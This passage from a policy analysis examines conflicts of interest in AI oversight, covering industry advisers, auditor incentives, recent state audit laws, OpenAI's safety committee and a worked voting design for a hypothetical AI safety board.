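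The EU's approach loses less expertise than a complete ban on industry members would, because the regulator can still hear from companies through the forum. Its weakness is that neither group controls a developer's internal information. Experts who have never worked on a frontier model may not know what to ask for, and the companies' representatives have little reason to tell them.

### Company chiefs as government advisers

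In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. The board could not make rules. Thirteen of its first 22 members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. The rest were mainly public officials, academics and leaders of civil rights groups.

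In November 2024 the department published a framework that the board had helped develop. It recommended voluntary steps for AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others. The developers on the board had helped write recommendations that applied to them, although infrastructure operators and civil rights groups had also taken part.

The board lasted nine months. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, and Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board. No statute required the board, so it had little protection against being ended. It ended too soon to show whether company chiefs would have weakened the department's policies.

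### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency from early 2025 while remaining at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days of service a year. Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, would normally have kept him out of decisions that directly affected his investments.

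The White House gave him two ethics waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the waivers, he had sold, or was selling, most of the relevant holdings, and the remaining interests were not substantial enough to be likely to affect his work. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of sales, so outsiders could not check how much he stood to gain.

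Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics said Sacks was shaping policy for industries he had invested in. The White House answered that he had dealt with potential conflicts and that his knowledge was valuable to the president's technology policy. His spokeswoman denied any conflict and said government service had cost him money.

The defence would be fairly strong if the main danger were that Sacks might favour a particular company, because one small stake among hundreds would matter little to him. But federal AI policy can raise or lower the value of the whole industry. An investor with 449 AI holdings can gain from light regulation even if each holding is small, so officials deciding whether to grant a waiver should consider their combined value. This does not show that the investments changed his advice. Sacks may have both invested in technology companies and opposed heavy regulation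 because he expected the technology to do well.

He left the White House post in March 2026 but now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. Gold reports that the Super Intelligence Force has asked the council to evaluate AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The government's next steps could therefore depend partly on the assessment of a council that an AI investor helps lead. The easier waiver test for advisory committees also applies to the council's members.

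Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to most of the frontier developers, so rules that slowed the training of new models could cut its sales.

Clayton used to chair the board of the investment company Apollo Global Management, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* reports that Apollo has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure. Any Apollo shares he kept would be a financial interest under section 208, although a former directorship is not a dual position. The force could answer doubts about all three men by publishing their current AI holdings and any waivers before it makes its recommendations.

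## Auditors and safety committees for AI companies

A regulator with no industry members on its board can still depend on people the industry pays. Testing a frontier model takes specialists and access to the developer's systems, so recent AI laws and proposals leave much of the work to private auditors. An auditor's conflict of interest can then affect the reports the board reads, even if no board member has a conflict.

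### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

An auditor has a reason to please whoever can hire or dismiss it. Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, writing it costs the firm 0.3 × $2 million × 5, or $3 million, on average. A firm interested only in profit will write the report if:

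*d* × *L* > *r* × *π* × *T*

Here *d* is the chance that someone later discovers a problem the auditor hid, and *L* is the auditor's loss if that happens. The added risk of dismissal is *r*, the yearly profit from the client is *π*, and the number of years the contract would otherwise last is *T*.

Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove this incentive, because the auditor's reward for leniency is next year's contract. A legislature can reduce *r* by letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor, and raise *d* by having a public body inspect auditors' work, as the PCAOB does for auditors of listed companies.

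An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013), suggests that these changes matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

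Because the researchers chose the group at random, the result avoids the selection problem that weakens the studies of drug advisers and bankers. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting the factories choose their auditors. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, and a second check may be less able to expose a lenient judgement than a false smoke reading.

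### A sponsor that hoped to become a certifier

Under the late March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state's attorney general would have designated at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have protected the developer from liability for anything short of intentional misconduct.

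The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill's sponsor, Fathom, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the bill's abbreviation for these certifiers. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. It was therefore promoting rules for a job it wanted, though not necessarily for selfish reasons, since people who think private certification is the best way to make AI safe would want to provide it.

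The bill did little to guard against such a conflict. Applicants would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans for certifying products. According to the committee's analysis, certifiers competing for clients would have had a reason to lower their standards. Developers would also have had less reason to look for dangers once they had a certificate. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but still puts cars that use it on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable.

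A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought AI changed too fast for traditional agencies. They argued that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts could already take a developer's compliance with good standards into account, so injured people did not need to lose any rights. Technology companies' trade groups also opposed the bill, because they feared that certifiers without industry members would lack practical knowledge.

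Legislators first weakened the liability protection to a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. The version that became law removed the protection and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A developer can still use a favourable audit in its defence, but the injured person can argue that the developer was careless or that the auditor missed something.

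### The commission that disappeared

By June 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), two seats would have gone to businesses that develop or use AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The other seats would have gone to an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the president of the state accountancy board and the attorney general.

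The governor would have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, an AI policy group, wanted the legislature to make some of the appointments so that no branch of government had undue influence. The Assembly committee's amendments gave each house one appointment. But they also gave the accountancy board president's seat to an accountant chosen by the governor, so the governor would still have appointed four members, a majority.

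That accountant was supposed to represent "the accounting and auditing profession", whose firms could sell audits under the commission's standards. Three of the seven members might therefore have had a commercial interest in those standards. If the commission had needed four votes to act, those three members could not have passed a standard on their own, and they could have blocked one on their own only if another member was absent.

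The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about fields as different as healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. Legislators eventually dropped the commission and gave a narrower job to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. The agency will set criteria for approving auditors, with help from working groups.

By law, the working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will therefore help shape the criteria for choosing the auditors of their employers' products. Rivalry may stop one company from promoting a criterion that only its favourite auditor meets, but every company may want to limit how much access an auditor should expect. The engineers have no vote, however, and the agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The law does not limit the number of company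 engineers or require them to disclose their shareholdings.

### What California's auditors may accept

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 covers auditors that want the state to designate them as "independent verification organizations", a status for those that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria.

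A designated auditor may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. When designating auditors, the agency must consider whether an auditor's operations or management depend on the company, and whether the auditor can reach conclusions free from the company's control. Designated auditors must report each year any funding changes that bear on their independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing auditors whose conflicts of interest impair their independence.

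The fee rule prevents the most blatant reward, a bonus for a favourable report. But a market rate may be hard to establish when only a handful of frontier developers buy audits. A developer could also reward a lenient auditor by buying other services from it. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit.

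AB 1405 addresses other services less directly. From 1 January 2029, people and companies must register with the agency if they sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the developer. It also may not conduct an audit if a business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. That test might rule out an auditor with a large consulting contract, but someone has to judge each case. Under the law, reasonable pay for the audit is not by itself a conflict.

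### The missing cooling-off period

An auditor may also go easy on a developer because she hopes to work there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill with two waiting periods meant "to prevent possible collusion". An auditor could not take a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months.

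Legislators removed the first waiting period. The final law bars a person from seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the company while she is taking part in the audit, but she can apply as soon as the audit ends. She might therefore soften her findings in the hope of an offer, without ever mentioning a job. A waiting period after the audit would have weakened that incentive, but it might also have discouraged experts from becoming auditors in a field where developers do much of the hiring.

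The second waiting period remains in a narrower form. An auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, she held a job at the company with material responsibility for, or material participation in, the subject of the audit. A former salesperson can audit the company's safety controls, but an engineer who recently built them cannot. This change is sensible because the engineer might be judging her own work, while the salesperson would not. If either still holds shares in the company, the general ban on financial conflicts could exclude that person.

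Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Practising accountants hold seven of that board's 15 seats, so public members hold a majority, unlike on most of the licensing boards that Allensworth surveyed. The arrangement uses an established disciplinary system, although the accountancy board may know little about AI.

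Trade groups have argued that AI auditing is too immature for compulsory audits. In the Senate analysis, the Business Software Alliance notes that the field lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and resources. California's two laws partly address this objection by starting to build an auditing profession before requiring frontier developers to use it. But if no one has to buy audits, audit firms may not invest enough in learning to conduct them.

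### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check its compliance.

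The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, filed in May 2026, applies the requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. As in California, the developer may pay the auditor a fee that does not depend on the audit's results. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, lists the same rules on fees and financial interests.

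The amendment is less strict about individuals. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, but the rules on auditors do not automatically exclude those people or set a waiting period before they can join the developer.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 |
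| Can the developer pay the auditor? | Yes, at market rates | Yes, if the pay is reasonable | Yes |
| Can pay depend on the results? | No | No express ban, but it could breach the general independence rule | No |
| Limits on changing jobs | None specific | No job talks during the audit; 12 months before auditing one's former area of work | None specific |

None of the three laws stops a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. Companies listed in the United States can also change auditors, but they must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain disagreements with the departing auditor. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI would impose little burden and would make it harder for a developer to search quietly for a more lenient auditor.

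The Illinois amendment gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. Developers may restrict copying and note-taking, or require auditors to read documents on company premises. These limits can protect valuable secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to prove later what it saw.

The developer then publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain why. State officials also receive a redacted copy. The audited company therefore decides first how much of the report its regulator reads. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal that would have a government center receive and review audit results. The center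 would also license auditors and could suspend them, although developers would still hire them.

An independent auditor's job can also be too narrow. The Illinois audit covers a developer's compliance with the law, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer with an undemanding framework might pass easily, although the law specifies which subjects the framework must cover, and outsiders can criticise a weak one because it is published.

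### The White House accord

A similar weakness affects the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with six executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company that signed the White House AI accord promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor, and designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the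 controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could find that a weak control is operating as intended.

Standards could close this gap, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. They know the technology best, and a safety technique that one of them shares could help the others. But loose standards would save them all money, and no public official has to approve what they agree on. In a similar arrangement, Nasdaq dealers kept prices high through an unwritten convention while their own association regulated them.

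Antitrust law provides some check. The companies could not claim the state's immunity for their joint decisions, because the government neither requires the standards nor supervises them. If they used the standards to shut out a rival, the rival might sue. But as with the licensing boards, antitrust law would be little help against standards that are too lax for all companies.

The board committee's value depends on how "independent" is defined. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* describes the committee as separate from management. A director who is separate from management can still gain from an early release if she owns shares. She may also owe her seat to someone she is supposed to oversee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who delays a model.

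The committee's tasks are to oversee the auditors, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. It would be stronger with the express power to appoint and dismiss the outside auditor. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committees of listed US companies have had that power over financial auditors, which makes it harder for an executive to fire an auditor who questions the accounts.

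Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. The accord has the advantage of applying to companies that might otherwise have waited years for a federal audit requirement, and it leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law. Journalists and employees can also measure a company's conduct against its public promise. But the accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

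### Anthropic's proposals for evaluators

Anthropic had asked for binding rules three months earlier. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Qualified third parties would test for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

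The company released a legislative framework with the essay, and the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes the framework at length. The framework would require a developer to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could have no major conflicts of interest.

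Besides checking compliance, the evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims, especially about the overall level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. Without such complaints, outsiders might not learn that the company had delayed answers or withheld access.

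The framework recognises that direct payment could compromise evaluators. It suggests that the government fund them or arrange for several developers to pay into a common pool. That would weaken the link between one developer's money and one evaluator's income, but developers would still choose their evaluators, so an evaluator paid from the pool may still expect fewer invitations after a harsh review. In Gujarat, the researchers changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen.

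Anthropic also has an interest in the rules it proposes. Compulsory evaluation would cost a smaller competitor a larger share of its revenue, and a company that already works with evaluators would have less to change. These advantages give legislators a reason to consult people who would neither pay the costs nor sell the evaluations, but not a reason to reject the framework, which would also expose Anthropic to public criticism.

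The framework includes government standards and possibly a licence for evaluators. In 2024 Anthropic favoured third-party testing but thought it was not yet obvious which standards would be appropriate. Much of the work on standards remains to be done, so a law that took effect quickly might make developers hire evaluators before anyone had agreed on what a competent evaluation involves.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

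OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but most of its original members under the company's current structure also helped run the business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors and received about 26 percent of its shares.

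The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the reorganisation because they oversee charitable assets. They agreed not to oppose it in exchange for several conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
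- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receive the safety information that its directors receive.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not also directors of the company.

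The last condition was necessary because the two boards were almost identical. When the reorganisation took effect, every foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the safety committee, whose other three members sat on both boards.

A director who sits on both an AI company's board and the safety committee that reviews its launches holds the parent-and-subsidiary form of dual position. As a board member, the director might vote for a plan that depends on launching a model in the spring, and then, as a committee member, help decide whether the launch is safe.

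If the committee of four decided by majority, halting a release would have taken three votes, so Kolter would have needed at least two of the three members who were also company directors to agree with him. If the vote had tied 2 to 2, the release could presumably have gone ahead. Recusal would not have helped, because if all three company directors had withdrawn, Kolter would have been the only member left.

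Adding one more foundation-only director, as the conditions required, would not change the balance of votes on the committee unless that person joined it. Even if the new director replaced one of the company directors there, the two outsiders would still need a third vote to halt a release. On a committee of three, two outsiders could do so without the agreement of anyone on the company's board.

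Some overlap may be useful, because company directors hear early about new models and commercial plans and can make sure staff carry out the committee's decisions. NASD found after 1996 that separating regulators from a business can cut them off from what its staff know. Kolter can attend company meetings, which addresses part of this problem without making him responsible for the company's results. OpenAI had also made the committee more independent before the reorganisation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the board created it in May 2024 but left that September, when Kolter became chair.

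Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had criticised the reorganisation, was cautiously optimistic about the conditions. He thought they could matter a great deal if the directors took them seriously, but might also have no practical effect. Compliance with the duty to ignore shareholders' interests is especially hard to verify. A director who approves a risky model can say that wide access to AI serves the mission, and outsiders would struggle to prove that she was thinking about revenue.

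Even with separate directors, the foundation would still have one conflict of interest, because it gains when the company's shares rise. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. Its directors could honestly believe that a successful launch would pay for more charitable work. The foundation could end that financial interest by selling its shares, and it could still appoint the company's directors if that power did not depend on the size of its stake.

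## A worked design for an AI safety board

OpenAI's safety committee had only one member who did not also help run the company. A government setting up an AI safety board could also struggle to find members with no stake in the board's decisions. FINRA can usually find industry members with no tie to a firm under investigation because it has more than 3,000 member firms. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the companies that sell them chips and computing power own shares in several of them.

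Developers also pay many of their staff partly in shares, so an engineer who leaves can still have a financial interest in the board's decisions. Former employees would otherwise be good candidates for independent seats, because few other people outside the companies have worked on a frontier model.

### Who owns whom in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Their shares carry no votes, but both companies still gain when the price rises. At the offering price, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion in total, so a regulatory decision that moved the price by 1 percent would change their value by about $3 billion.

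Other suppliers bought shares at the same time. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC as buyers of $26 billion of non-voting shares. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion worth.

Several of these companies also own part of OpenAI. Microsoft held about 24 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon has invested $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times. Nvidia has invested in both developers, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026).

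Under a rule like section 208, which treats an employer's financial interests as the member's own, these holdings would keep many people out of individual cases. The table gives each employer's main tie to three developers:

| Member's employer | Case about OpenAI | Case about Anthropic | Case about Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shareholder | Shareholder | Rival |
| Microsoft | Shareholder | Shareholder | Rival |
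| Nvidia | Shareholder | Shareholder | Supplier |
| Google | Rival | Shareholder | The accused company |
| SpaceX | Rival | Supplier and rival | Rival |

A member employed by a shareholder or by the accused company would have to withdraw from any decision that predictably affects the developer's value. Whether a member employed by a rival or supplier would have to withdraw depends on the decision. SpaceX is in the table because it owns the developer xAI and rents computing capacity to Anthropic, according to an Anthropic announcement on the website of GIC, an Anthropic investor.

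Selling the shares would not end these conflicts, because the companies also trade with each other. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, however much computing power it uses. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. In *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Reuters calculated that the marketplaces kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. At those rates, a model that generated $1 billion in revenue for Anthropic would earn the cloud companies about $70 million in fees.

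OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's sales, accounting for $10 billion of its revenue in the September quarter, about 11 percent of the total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Nvidia has guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for a data centre project in Ohio that Mint's *Will Nvidia cut AI startup funding after Jensen Huang’s exit?* (2026) links to OpenAI. An Nvidia employee on the board would therefore have reason to worry about any decision that made it harder for OpenAI to pay its bills.

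Google gains as a shareholder if Anthropic does well, but may lose customers for its Gemini models. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A Google employee might therefore be too lenient or too harsh towards Anthropic, and nobody could safely assume that the two motives would cancel out.

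Giving the supplier's seat to a smaller cloud company would help only a little. Mint reports that Nvidia has invested in Lambda, Nscale and Crusoe, which all rent out computing power. An employee of one of them might not have to withdraw from a case about OpenAI, but her company would still depend on Nvidia, a supplier with a large stake in the outcome.

The independent seats also need a broad ban on shareholdings. It should cover the main suppliers as well as the developers, since Nvidia's shares could fall if the board slowed the training of new models. Jensen Huang left his job as Nvidia's chief executive in November, but he would still be ineligible if he kept his Nvidia shares. The ban should exempt diversified funds, as US ethics rules do, because otherwise it would exclude almost anyone with a pension.

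Research grants are harder to judge. The OpenAI Foundation held an interest in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A professor with one of these grants is funded by an OpenAI shareholder, even if she has no shares herself. Excluding every grant holder could rule out many of the outside experts the board needs, so a limit on recent grants from any one developer or its foundation seems more practical.

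### Nine seats and five votes

This hypothetical board has nine members. Five are independent, two work for AI developers (here OpenAI and Anthropic), one works for a cloud or chip supplier (here Amazon), and one works for a bank that uses AI. A decision needs five votes, including at least three from independent members.

When everyone votes, the four industry members cannot pass a measure without the support of at least three of the five independents. They need only one independent to block a measure, because the independents must all agree to pass it without industry support. The industry members can therefore block a decision more easily than they can impose one.

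Recusals make blocking easier, as the quorum formula predicts. One repair is to require a majority of the members eligible to vote, while keeping the minimum of three independent votes:

| Members eligible to vote | Who can block if five votes are always needed | Votes needed under an eligible majority | Who can block under an eligible majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Any five members, or three independents | 5 | Any five members, or three independents |
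| Five independents and two industry members | Any three members | 4 | Any four members, or three independents |
| Five independents | Any one member | 3 | Any three members |

### A case against one developer

Suppose the board has to decide whether to fine OpenAI for skipping a required test. OpenAI's member withdraws, and so does Amazon's, because Amazon owns part of OpenAI. Seven members remain, so the board can act, but any three of them can now prevent a fine.

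One of the seven works for Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. If four independents favour the fine while the fifth and the bank's member oppose it, Anthropic's employee casts the deciding vote. OpenAI could object to being judged by a competitor, as the optometrists in Alabama did. The safer rule is for rivals to withdraw as well, which leaves six members. Because the fine would still need five votes, any two of them could block it.

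Requiring a majority of eligible members works well in this case. With six eligible, a majority is four, so four independents could impose the fine alone, or three could do so with the bank's support. Substitutes would add little unless some of the independents were also absent. The board would lose little industry advice, since OpenAI would present its own defence and the staff could call engineers from other companies as witnesses.

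If the vote fails, the default should be no fine, because a fine without enough votes would punish a company that the board had not found guilty. OpenAI would gain from this default, and if it had broken the rules, competitors that paid for the test would be at a disadvantage.

Whether OpenAI may keep selling the model during the case is a separate question. If sales continue, OpenAI and its investors keep their income, while the public bears the risk of any danger the missing test would have found. If sales stop, rivals can win OpenAI's customers even if the accusation proves false. A short suspension until OpenAI runs the test would cost less than one that lasts until the case ends.

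More members could have to withdraw if the seats were assigned differently. If Google held OpenAI's seat and the case concerned Anthropic, Anthropic's employee would have to withdraw because of their job, and Google's and Amazon's employees because their employers own shares in Anthropic. Again, only the five independents and the bank's member would remain.

### A rule for the whole industry

Suppose the board proposes a rule giving outside testers 30 days to examine every new frontier model before its release. The developers would face costs and delays, and Amazon sells their models and owns shares in their companies. The bank would pay more if developers passed on the cost. So all four industry members withdraw, and the five independents must all agree.

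A single absence would then prevent a decision. If each independent is available for 95 percent of meetings, and their absences are unrelated, all five will be available for only 77 percent. Disagreement is a bigger problem. If each of the five supports the rule with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all five support it is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent

If three votes were enough, the chance would rise to 94 percent. Members who discuss a proposal influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but unanimity would still give each member a veto over every industry-wide rule.

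Requiring a majority of eligible members solves this problem but lets three people write rules for an entire industry. Requiring four of the five would be a compromise. A rule would have a 74 percent chance of passing in the same example, but the board could not act if two of the five were absent. Three votes seem enough if a public agency must then review the rule's substance.

Substitutes could fill the empty seats, but they would have to be independent too, and the main reason for having industry members is that qualified outsiders are scarce. If the government can find four independent substitutes who understand frontier models, it could appoint them as regular members instead of people from industry. If it can't, the substitutes will know too little to help. The bank's seat is an exception, because it would be fairly easy to find a substitute who understands how businesses use AI but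 does not work for an affected company.

Letting the industry advise without voting is more useful here than in the case against OpenAI. Developers know how long a test takes and which parts of a draft might be unworkable. They should give this advice in writing and in public, so that other experts can challenge it. Because section 208 also covers advice, a federal law would have to expressly permit it, or the companies would have to send representatives who do not sit on the board.

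If the rule fails under a release default, developers can keep releasing models under the old rules. This benefits the four companies with seats and the developers that do the least testing. If the decision is wrong, it would allow any harm that the 30 days of testing would have prevented.

A delay default would stop every new frontier release until the board agreed on a rule. It would put strong pressure on developers to support a workable proposal, but also reward companies whose models were already on the market. If the board still required unanimity, one member could block all new frontier releases by refusing to vote for any rule. Neither default is satisfactory for a general rule. Thomas's deadline, after which the supervising agency can write the rule itself, would work better.

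### An urgent release

The choice between release and delay is hardest when the board must decide quickly about a single model. Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two days, and late tests suggest that it can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The members from Anthropic and Amazon withdraw. Two independents, the bank's member and OpenAI's member vote to allow the release, and the other three independents vote to delay it. OpenAI's member may hope that the board will be equally lenient with her employer's next model.

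Neither release nor delay has five votes. Counting the threshold over eligible members lowers it to four, but that doesn't settle the decision. Release has four votes, but only two are from independents, which is too few. Delay has enough independents, with three, but no other votes. If OpenAI's member withdrew because OpenAI is a rival, the board would tie 3–3.

Two independent substitutes would cast the deciding votes. Release would need the support of at least one of them, while delay would need both. If each substitute was equally likely to vote either way, the board would approve release three times out of four, largely because two industry members would already have voted for it. The substitutes would have to read confidential test results within two days, so the board would need to clear and brief them long before any emergency. Anthropic's engineers could explain the results, but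 their advice would not break the deadlock.

The law therefore has to specify a default. A default of release benefits Anthropic, its investors and its customers, including software companies that could use the model to find and fix their own flaws. If release is the wrong decision, criminals may exploit those flaws before the companies fix them, and the harm may fall on people who have never used the model, such as those whose hospitals or banks stop working.

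A delay default benefits potential victims, but also competitors that already sell similar models. If the model is safe, customers wait unnecessarily and Anthropic loses sales. Missing a sales target could also cost it outside funding. Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, $30 billion of it dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie this $30 billion to revenue targets.

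In simplified form, delay is the better choice if:

*p* × *c* × *H* > *b* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance that an immediate release would cause serious harm, *H* is the cost of that harm, and *c* is the chance that a delay would let someone prevent it. The delay lasts *t* days, and *b* is the daily benefit of having the model available, which should include what users gain as well as the developer's income.

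Suppose the model is worth $20 million a day, so a 30-day delay costs $600 million. If the possible harm is $50 billion and the delay has an even chance of preventing it, delay is better when the probability of that harm without a delay exceeds 2.4 percent. If the possible harm is $5 billion, the probability must exceed 24 percent. These numbers are invented, and real members would probably disagree about all of them. But the comparison shows why the same default might not suit both a minor update and a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

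The board can also correct a mistaken delay more easily than a mistaken approval. It can end a delay at any time. After an approval, it can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, nobody can recall them.

The default also affects what developers do before the vote. A developer has less reason to hand over worrying results early if deadlock means release, because a board that is still arguing on the release date cannot stop the release. If deadlock means delay, the developer has a reason to submit complete results early and answer questions quickly.

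If the board cannot reach a decision, delaying the model's release seems the better default when tests find a dangerous capability or the developer plans to publish the weights. Allowing release makes more sense for small updates to models the board has already approved. A delay should have a time limit, perhaps 30 days, after which the head of the supervising agency must decide and publish reasons. Otherwise, three members could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely by refusing to vote for it. Sending the decision to the agency would give the president more influence, so the deadline should not be so short that the board rarely has time to decide.

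### The same board without industry members

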